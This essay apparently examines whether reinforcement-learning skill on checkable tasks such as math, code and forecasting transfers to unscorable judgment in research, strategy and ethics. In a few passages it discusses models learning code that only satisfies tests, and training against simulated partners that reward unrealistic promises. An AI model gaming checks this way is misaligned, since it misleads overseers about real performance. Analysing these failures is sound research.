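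In *Can One Domain Help Others* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to as much as 24.08 but made it worse at coding. That conflicts with the large coding gains that Yin and colleagues saw, and answer format may explain some of the difference. Yin and colleagues' model scored 7.3 on the coding test after one pass through the mathematics prompts and 81.1 after five. They attribute such early swings mostly to how quickly a model learns the expected answer format, so a coding score can change a lot without much change in the ability to program.

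*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six checkable domains with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Practice in other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, the subjects that models see most during pretraining. If that exposure explains the improvement, then practice elsewhere mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. This would support the argument at step 6, because it suggests that transfer into ethics or strategy would also depend on what the model had already learned about them from text.

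Mixing several domains in training seems to help. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2026) reports gains of 12.8% and 11.3% on two demanding tests outside mathematics, and larger gains in mathematics. But Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, wrote that the conditions for robust generalization from verifiable rewards "remain poorly understood". They used questions about cause and effect for their tests because they could vary the type and complexity of the question separately.

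A few newer studies use larger models on longer, multi-step tasks. In *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) trained GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support department, where experts had designed the tasks and written checkable rubrics. After one pass through the training tasks, its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Daniel Vaughan's blog post *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Agentic RL* (2026) describes a study in which training on non-coding tasks made a model with about 122 billion weights better at software engineering. This account is second-hand, but if it holds up, the transfer is more impressive than transfer from puzzles to algebra.

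Still, these larger studies also used tests or checkable rubrics to score both the training tasks and the tasks used to test transfer. They make it more plausible that broad training produces broad skill, but the evidence on step 5 still lacks a measure of how much of that skill carries over to tasks that no program can score.

### Amodei's analogy with pretraining

Amodei bases his case for transfer on what he saw in pretraining. He told Patel in February 2026 that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of text, mostly fan fiction as he recalled, and did not generalize well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of internet text. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics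 competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. In his view, they don't need to cover every skill, just as pretraining didn't need to cover every possible sentence.

Amodei is about 90% confident that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt is about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that anyone who puts this much weight on verification must doubt that the models generalize, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that he was almost sure they would, because the generalization is already visible. If it falls short, he expects AI systems to do all the verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

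One weakness of the analogy is that uncheckable tasks can't be scored the way text can. Any piece of text has a next word, so OpenAI's researchers could measure how badly GPT-1 generalized to news articles, legal documents or anything else, and Amodei mentions these measurements himself. Nobody has an equivalent score for a Mars plan before the rocket flies. GPT-2 became good at many kinds of text by training on many kinds of text, so the closest parallel in reinforcement learning would be to add the hard, uncheckable tasks to the training, but that would require the missing score.

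Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and he cited no measurement in his reply to Patel. He also sees internal results that outsiders don't, so his claim deserves some weight, but a reader can't tell which unverifiable tasks he has in mind or how anyone scored them.

### Writing, and the tasks that resist

In reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues agree that models are already good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but they don't think transfer from mathematics or code explains it. People can reliably tell whether a piece of writing is good, so developers can train on their opinions. On this account, models write well because they practised writing or something close to it, with feedback from people or from a model that critiques the work. Human feedback is unreliable on hard-to-supervise tasks, so success at writing is no reason to expect success on them.

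The experiments of Yin and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. Most of the improvement in chat required a reward that represents human preferences. Without that reward, the model levelled off early, scoring 27.2 on chat after five passes and 29.9 after fifteen. The model that practised chat with the reward model rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period. Amodei could reply that a model with 4 billion weights, trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, resembles GPT-1 more than GPT-2, and nobody outside the laboratories can rule that out.

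Some evidence from Anthropic points the other way. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, who works there, is optimistic overall but reports that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they had focused their research on supervising such tasks for a good part of 2025. They don't know why, but Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that work through reasoning can't show a gain on them.

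Ten pages of deliberation may do no better than a first impression at guessing which of two poems readers will like, so a method that makes a model deliberate well would look useless if that were the labelled task. The same method might help a lot with choosing a research direction, but nobody has reliable labels for that. If Leike's guess is right, the failure is partly a measurement problem and is weaker evidence for step 5 than it first appears. In that case, a technique's success on a labelled fuzzy task also wouldn't be strong evidence that it works on unlabelled ones.

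Leike thinks his field can work around the problem. It can use existing alignment measures, and for the rest it can write a rubric, train against it and refine it until it is hard to exploit. Models with poor research taste could try many ideas, keep the ones that prove interesting and replicate those results many times. He also notes that his colleagues spend only a small part of their time on decisions of taste. His goal is a model that is as good as human researchers and whose work they can still read and understand. Reaching it wouldn't contradict step 5, because it doesn't require judgment beyond the human level.

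Jacob Pfau, who wrote the UK AI Security Institute paper with Bowkis, Buhl and Irving, argued in a comment under the post that all the work requires judgment, including tasks that look checkable. A model that writes a codebase makes dozens of small decisions about how to structure it, which results to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking them all is impractical, so rubrics and filters for the "taste" part would miss many mistakes.

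Pfau also gave a reason to expect transfer to get worse as models improve. Human data currently pairs checkable work with related judgments. For example, mathematicians explain their proofs to other people, so a model has seen many proofs alongside good explanations of why they work. Once a model proves things that no person has proved, it has no human explanations of those proofs to learn from. Developers would depend more on people's preferences about which explanation sounds best, and Pfau calls these preferences "a much shakier training signal". A person may prefer a clear explanation that leaves out the proof's key step.

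His argument is a prediction and might be wrong. Skill at explaining could extend to new proofs, as a good teacher can explain a result he learned yesterday. But students have tested that teacher on other material, while the worry here is that the people who judge the explanation can't follow the proof. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) takes a similar view of the general problem, calling it "unclear" how to supervise models on fuzzy tasks up to and beyond expert level. It limits its own method to cases where people could judge the answers if they had the time.

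### When to trust a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues propose choosing training proxies deliberately instead of hoping that training on a broad mix of tasks will generalize. In their example, the developer wants a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether an AI system behaves honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts those results well may have learned what makes systems behave honestly or dishonestly. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may have learned only the quirks of the tests.

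Developers can also invent a checkable proxy for a task. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks such as creative writing into a game in which the program secretly makes one player a spy. Players earn rewards for attracting few votes as the suspected spy or for identifying the spy. The program can check both exactly, but whether the reward makes a model a better writer depends on how closely skill at the game resembles skill at writing.

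To calculate the share carried over, Yin and colleagues needed chat scores for both the model trained on mathematics and the model trained on chat. Proxies are difficult to validate because researchers can't calculate this share without a way to score the true task. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn to score the true task better, at least well enough to test the proxy, or they could understand generalization well enough to predict what training on a given proxy will produce without scoring the true task.

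Coding is one case where researchers could score the true task. A coding benchmark checks whether a change passes the tests, but a project's owners want a change they would accept. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR cautions that the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't necessarily show a limit on what they can do.

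This measurement has to be repeated as training continues, because training can alter the share of passing changes that the maintainers would accept. Suppose a model passes the tests on 40% of tasks and the maintainers would accept half of those changes, so it succeeds at the true task 20% of the time. Further training might raise the pass rate to 80% but teach the model to write code that only satisfies the tests. If the maintainers would then accept only a quarter of the passing changes, true success would still be 20%.

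### Predicting citations to learn scientific taste

Research judgment is closer to the tasks that step 5 is about, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy for it. The true task is to propose research that turns out to matter. In the proxy task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and picks the one that received more citations. Tong, Li and colleagues made 720,341 such pairs from papers published through 2024. Because a program could check every answer, they trained models with a reward of 1 or 0, in the same way as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

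The training worked on the proxy task. A model counted as right only if it chose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model. It also improved on papers from 2025, published after the training period, and rose from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two papers got better scores from conference reviewers. The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues matched pairs by author and institution or by topic, so the model wasn't simply recognising fashionable subjects or famous laboratories.

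Tong and colleagues also trained a version on computer science papers alone. It improved by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 for the version trained on all fields. That is a little over a third of the gain in each subject, so the skill again carried over only partly, even though the task was the same.

The true task, proposing research ideas, was a further step from predicting citations. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the citation predictor as a reward model to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas for recent papers. Three leading language models compared its ideas with the starting model's and chose the new ones 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from the same predictor before its citation training. So most of the apparent gain came from training on a model's scores for research ideas, and the citation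 training added 8.5 points.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The evidence that they are better comes from the judgments of three language models, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. If those models favor ideas that sound ambitious, the trained model may have learned to sound ambitious. Testing this would require carrying out a random sample of the ideas from before and after training, which is expensive, and then waiting to see which ones mattered.

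A citation count is exact, but it records which papers other scientists chose to cite, so it can contain a shared mistake, as physicists' opinions about the aether did. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which scores proposals by how closely they match later publications, reports the same weakness. Its measure favours mainstream work and gives a low score to a strong, original proposal that nobody pursued. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) avoids some of this by using benchmark results instead of popularity, but it states that it hasn't yet measured how much its predictor helps with choosing ideas.

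Training on proxies such as citations could well make a model a better judge of research than most graduate students. But citations are the wrong target for training a model to judge research better than the whole field does, however well the skill transfers.

### Testing proxies where the answers are known

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing proxies on research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. Because researchers know the solutions but the model doesn't, they can train copies of the model on different proxies and see which copy does best. Weaker models with older training data would have more solved problems to work on. This test wouldn't require a theory of generalization, and it could quickly reveal that a popular proxy is useless.

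Small changes can matter a great deal in such tests, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one experiment, they trained a probe on simple comparisons of which number is larger. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to tell true statements from false ones. They then used the probe to pick out malicious computer commands. Given one malicious and one safe sequence of commands, the probe on a 70-billion-weight model ranked them correctly 87% of the time. On an 8-billion-weight model from the same family, the probe was right 67% of the time, while another method reached 75%.

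Surprisingly, comparing numbers can help with spotting malicious commands, but this proxy looked good on the larger model and poor on the smaller one, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. Canavan and colleagues could see this because they had the correct labels. They warn that without labels a method's failure may "remain silent" until it causes serious harm.

Testing on solved problems has a milder form of the same limit. The researchers can check whether a proxy helps a model reach answers that people eventually found, possibly including answers that contradicted expert opinion at the model's training cutoff. On unsolved problems, they would have to assume that the proxy still works.

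## Forecasting, where the answer arrives late

A program can usually score a forecast once the question has resolved, which is forecasters' term for the answer becoming known. People often list forecasting among the tasks that no program can check, because nobody knows the answer when they make the forecast. The later score doesn't rely on anybody's opinion, since what forecasters think has no effect on whether a volcano erupts before March. This is an advantage over citation counts, which depend on what other scientists think of a paper, so a model that learns from them can learn those scientists' mistakes.

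A one-year forecast does well on Wei's five properties of checkable tasks, except speed and low noise. Developers can avoid much of the delay by training on old questions whose answers are already known. The noise is harder to avoid, so they need a very large number of questions.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *q*. Let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of the forecast is

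(*q* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is *p*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty in the event, which no forecaster can remove. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for missing the true chance, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% therefore expects the best score from saying 80%. Statisticians call such a score "proper".

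If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *o* instead of its square, a forecaster facing an 80% chance would do best to claim certainty, because the expected penalty, 0.8 − 0.6*q*, is lowest at *q* = 1. A reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise also gives the model no reason to say 80% instead of 99%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

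The same work describes a small change that fixes the problem. The model picks an option and scores 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. An option it rated at 70% therefore earns 0.3 if right and −0.7 if wrong. On average, the policy gradient with this reward is exactly half the negative gradient of the Brier score, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train a model to give calibrated probabilities.

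### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance is 0.8, and one forecaster says 0.8 while another says 0.7.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Advantage of saying 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.01 |

The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question. The advantage on a single question is either 0.05 or −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.08/√*n*, so 0.01 equals two standard errors when *n* is 256. Even with that many questions, the measured gap would fall below two standard errors about half the time. A test that usually detects the difference needs around 500 questions.

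For other probabilities *p*, the number of questions needed is about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ², where δ is the distance between the worse forecast and the truth. Halving that distance quadruples the number of questions.

Training has the same problem. In this example, the event doesn't happen one time in five, and the reward then favours the worse forecast. The checker records the outcome correctly, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 0.8 was a good forecast. Training averages over many questions, so these misleading rewards mostly cancel out if the questions are independent.

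### Training on questions that have already resolved

A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends, so it has not learned about later events. A developer can collect questions about events that have happened since, ask the model to forecast the outcomes, and score its answers immediately.

An early example is *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), by Benjamin Turtel and colleagues. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, Turtel's group trained models on yes/no questions with the Brier score as the reward. Chandak and Goel's group followed Turtel's in leaving out one step of DeepSeek's method, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation across the group of attempts. This division exaggerates small differences when a model's forecasts are nearly alike. If half of 16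 attempts give 0.69 and half give 0.71, their Brier scores differ by only 0.012, but dividing turns the gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The model would get as strong a push as if half its attempts had given 0.1 and half 0.9. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that a model with 14 billion weights trained on scores of this kind matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated, meaning that events it rated at 70%, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time.

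Chandak and colleagues wanted questions with more than two possible answers, because a model can get a yes/no question right half the time with bad reasoning. They had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Another model discarded about 90% of them, which left 52,183. The model being trained gave its best guess and a probability *q* that it was right. Its score was 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct guess and −*q*² for a wrong one.

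They compared three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone made the models so overconfident that they scored worse than a model that always gave a probability of zero. With the Brier-style score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. If its best guess on a hard question has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with 10% confidence earns only 0.01 on average, barely more than answering "Unknown". Adding 1 for a correct answer raises that average to 0.11 without changing the best value of *q*, because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and the model was more accurate than with the Brier-style score alone.

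The final model has 8 billion weights. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. It was more accurate than a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, though some other large models were more accurate than it was. Its calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting. Step 5 has to allow for this kind of transfer, although people already know the answers on those tests.

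Later projects used larger models and tried other rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a model on several proper scores and tested them on 965 new questions. Every copy had a lower Brier score than the starting model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome gave the best calibration. The copies also generated different amounts of text during training, so the reward may not explain all the differences. *AlphaBet* (2026) applies the negative Brier score to agents that forecast the same question on several dates, adds a penalty for badly formatted answers, and proves that the penalty doesn't change which forecasts are best.

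Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting startup Mantic, describes training GPT-OSS-120B on around 10,000 yes/no questions. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, this training raised the model's score on a test of past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, where higher is better, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

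### How past questions mislead

This training fails most easily when the answer leaks. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions left after their first filters contained the answer in their own text. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Search engines also leak answers, because websites update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly copies of the news and withheld anything published in the month before a question resolved.

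The model may also have learned the answer in training. Its developers may be vague about when its training data ends, and telling it to ignore what it has learned doesn't work. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to act as if they hadn't learned an outcome still differed by 52% from those of models that hadn't learned it. For this reason, the paper treats as unreliable several claims that AI systems had matched the best human forecasters on past questions.

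Choosing the questions after the events causes another fault. An article about a new prime minister leads to a question about who it will be, but an uneventful week in parliament produces no article and so no question. A forecaster working beforehand would also have to consider that the vote might not happen. A training set built this way contains too many events that occurred, and it could teach a model to answer yes too often on yes/no questions. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge a related bias from relying on news, which also reports some events late.

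Events are also correlated. A sudden war can change the answers to hundreds of questions about oil, shipping and elections. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, then 256 questions carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and adding more questions from the same period can never raise that number above 20. A model trained on one eventful year might learn a rule that happened to work that year, and the rule would also score well on a test set from the same year.

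Live questions remove the first two faults, but training has to wait for the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and reasoning, and updates the weights once the answers come in. The project reports that its models improved over time. Correlation remains a problem, since questions written on the same day share the same news.

### Against the best human forecasters

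Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters, 300 days ahead, could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems on questions that have no answer yet when forecasters submit their predictions. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and the others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the startup Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on the market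 questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares them with newer AI forecasts by adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. It says this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this frozen human baseline. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection is fair.

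Another weakness of the market questions is that each comes with the current market price, so a forecaster can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price, and that none beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system may therefore match people on these questions mostly by learning when not to depart from a good price.

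Metaculus runs a more direct test by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 82% of the professionals'.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
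|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus had 99 shared questions in spring, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the teams could have been equally good or either slightly ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

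The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million. The Hindustan Times article doesn't describe his method. On that budget, he is unlikely to have trained a large model, though he could have adapted a small one.

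According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each Cup has about fifty questions. The earlier example needed five times as many to separate 0.8 from 0.7, so the winner among hundreds of entrants was probably both skilful and lucky. Three bots in the top five are better evidence than one win. The Cup also rewards whoever is closest to the answer for longest, which suits a program that can check the news all day. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

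The direct tests suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but the tests don't yet show that AI systems are better.

### What the forecasting skill comes from

Outcome training explains only part of AI forecasters' progress so far. In the first four seasons of the Metaculus bot tournaments, the choice of model mattered most. Bots that simply asked a leading general model for a forecast finished in the top five, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* found that clever prompting couldn't raise a weaker model to the same level.

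The software around the model matters too. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat plain versions of the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. New general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software added as much as roughly nine months of model progress. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research tools in parallel and combines repeated forecasts from commercial models, according to its maker.

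Much of that software searches for information. In one live test, removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. If its score with search was the 0.100 that the synthesis reports for the live test, its score without search would be about 0.36, worse than always answering 50%. News extracts raised the accuracy of Chandak and colleagues' models by 9% to 18%. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), one forecaster writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the agent of a startup he works with read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board.

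Outcome training helps weaker models most. It made a Llama model with 8 billion weights 25 percentage points more accurate, but according to the synthesis, none of the open models trained this way matched the best general models of their time. The contributions are hard to add up because the tests use different scales and the general models have already had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which could supply some of the same skill. The Llama model hadn't had that earlier training, which may be one reason it gained so much.

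These results partly support step 6, the claim that superhuman judgment in uncheckable domains must come from pretraining, because the models had most of their skill before they were trained on forecasts. But step 6 leaves out search, which adds knowledge that the model never saw in pretraining. A system that reads every relevant document in every language might forecast better than people without judging any single document better than they do.

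An experiment in *AI Forecasting in 2026* also suggests why outcomes make a better target than opinions. Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring a model's forecasts closer to the crowd's. The tuned prompt matched the crowd more closely but then did worse on real questions, averaging 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original prompt. Nobody has tested why, and the crowd's forecasts may have been out of date. Still, as bots approach the crowd in accuracy, they can learn less from copying the crowd.

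### Questions that resolve too late, too rarely or never

Outcome training needs many resolved questions, and some kinds of forecasts will never have enough. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored until then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies only one study of twenty-five-year forecasts, and its forecasters were human. A developer could instead ask a model with no recent knowledge about events that have already happened. Since models can't convincingly pretend to be ignorant, this would probably require training a new one only on older text.

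A developer can check whether long-range forecasts are consistent before the outcomes are known, for example by testing whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues' training improved such measures on questions running to 2028, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Short-range success may also depend on the world changing slowly. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. According to Astral Codex Ten, this approach has repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The essay's examples include a forecast from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Some experts reply that progress in different AI abilities is correlated, so many wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake.

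Rare events add another problem because they provide too few cases to check forecasts against. By the formula above, distinguishing an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes about 16,000 independent cases. With 200 countries to watch, that would take 80 years, and the outcomes in different countries would have to be independent. For an event that would affect the whole world at once, such as a nuclear war, there is only one case a year.

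Some forecasts are about choices that nobody makes. If a company asks what would happen if it entered the Indian market and then stays out, there is no outcome to check the forecast against. Outcomes that do arrive can also mislead. Suppose flood defences cut the chance of a flood from 40% to 20% in dangerous years and from 10% to 5% in ordinary years, and a government builds them only in dangerous years. Floods then occur in 20% of years with defences and 10% of years without. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn those rates, which are accurate as forecasts, but anyone who used them as advice would conclude that defences make floods more likely.

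One remedy is to include more circumstances in the question, such as whether the year is dangerous, and compare only cases where those circumstances match. This accounts only for circumstances somebody thought to include, and in this example it would give no information about dangerous years without defences, because there weren't any.

About a year before Astral Codex Ten's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then compare the outcomes of both choices, which they can't do with a real government or company.

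## Strategy and ethics, where no outcome settles the answer

Automatic checking fails for strategy and ethics for different reasons. A company's strategy has an outcome, but it comes years later and depends partly on luck, and the company can't replay the decision the way a Freeciv player can. In ethics, no later event settles whether a son was right to move his father into a care home, and people disagree about whether there is any fact for a verdict to match.

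### Why one success proves little

Suppose that a sound plan for entering a market succeeds 60% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, because exchange rates, rivals and luck also matter. An outsider who can't tell the plans apart starts at even odds. If the company succeeds, the chance that its plan was sound becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

One success has raised the outsider's confidence that the plan was sound from 50% to 60%. To be 95% sure, he would need to see eight more successes than failures. A sound plan would take about forty launches on average to build up that lead, but a company enters India only once.

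The accounts also don't show what the rejected option would have earned. Suppose the Indian shops earn 10 million, and the same money spent on the company's website would have earned 15 million. The plan made a profit but was still the worse choice, and nobody sees the 15 million. Outcome-based reinforcement learning depends on this kind of comparison. DeepSeek's method, for example, scores each attempt against the average reward of a group of attempts. With a single attempt, the average is that attempt's own reward, so its advantage is zero whether the company triples its money or goes bankrupt.

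Pooling the past decisions of thousands of companies would average out some of the luck. But the companies that entered India mostly expected to do well there, so comparing them with those that stayed out would mislead a model, as with the flood defences. Rivals also adapt to what a company does. In *FM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model runs a football club for 20 simulated years, the other clubs respond to the model's moves, so a winning move becomes less effective with use. Old records of real companies similarly show what worked against competitors who have since changed.

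### Simulated companies

A simulated company removes these problems, at least inside the simulation. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has language models run a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. The model starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. The model gets no direct measure of how satisfied its customers are or what they would be willing to pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and simulated social media.

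Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting balance, and not in every run. The other models often went bankrupt. A program that follows fixed rules did better than all the models.

A developer could use the final cash as a verifiable reward and let a model play the same 500 days thousands of times. Chen and colleagues gave different parts of the simulated world their own streams of random numbers, so a researcher can change one decision, repeat the run with much the same luck, and see what would have happened.

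But the model would be learning to run NovaMind, the simulated company. In the simulator, rivals catch up faster when the company improves its product for everyone than when it improves the product for one group of customers. That may be true of real software markets, but a model trained on the simulator would learn it as a fact because Chen and colleagues built it in. Whether rivals will copy a product is the sort of question a company needs a strategist to judge.

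The problem is worse when a language model plays the other people. Chen and colleagues note that in Vending-Bench, an earlier simulated business, a supplier played by a language model can reward unrealistic promises. Training against such a supplier would teach a model to make such promises.

The choice of simulator can also reverse the result. Fixed rules beat every language model at running NovaMind. In *FM-Bench*, every language model lasted the full 20 years, while the simple scripted programs failed in 7 of their 9 runs. The first comparison measures cash and the second measures survival, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest different answers to whether language models manage organisations better than simple rules.

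War games and negotiation games are the same kind of verifier. In Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain over alliances before moving their armies, the rules settle who wins, but winning doesn't show that the same bargaining would work on a real government, whose aims nobody has written down.

### Judging ventures before the result

Some strategic judgments can be checked quickly against real outcomes. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models and people forecast fundraising results for 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and all forecasts were made before anyone knew the results. Each model read two anonymous summaries at a time and predicted which project would raise more money. Every pair was presented in both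 orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided up the same comparisons, and three people with MBA training and professional experience in fields such as investment banking each ranked all 30 projects.

In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster put the projects in exactly the right order, and 0 means the order was no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
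|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three experts | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three experts | 0.04 | 52% |

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Gemini was the best of about twenty models, so its score probably includes some luck. With only 30 projects, its lead over the best expert has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The experts were business school students or recent graduates, not investors with long track records.

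A few projects raised most of the money, so Csaszar and colleagues also measured the share of the top five projects' money that each forecaster's top five picks captured. Of their measures, this is the closest to what an investor cares about. The managers' combined ranking captured 85%, about as much as the leading models, while the best expert captured 50%.

Even so, several general-purpose models, given only a prompt, ranked the projects better than any of the three experts. Across 19 models, skill at this task correlated with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, but barely with scores on a coding benchmark. This is weak support for step 5, the claim that skill on checkable tasks doesn't carry over far enough. It is weak because the sample was small and Humanity's Last Exam itself has an answer key.

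This task was checkable because every project goes ahead whatever the forecaster thinks, so somebody who picks project A still finds out how much project B raised. Kickstarter also has many finished projects, so a developer could train on them as on any other resolved forecasts. In most strategy, though, a company chooses a plan for itself, and its choice determines which outcome anybody sees. Csaszar and colleagues say their test leaves out settings such as acquisitions, where the result depends partly on how well the buyer runs what it bought, and markets where competitors react.

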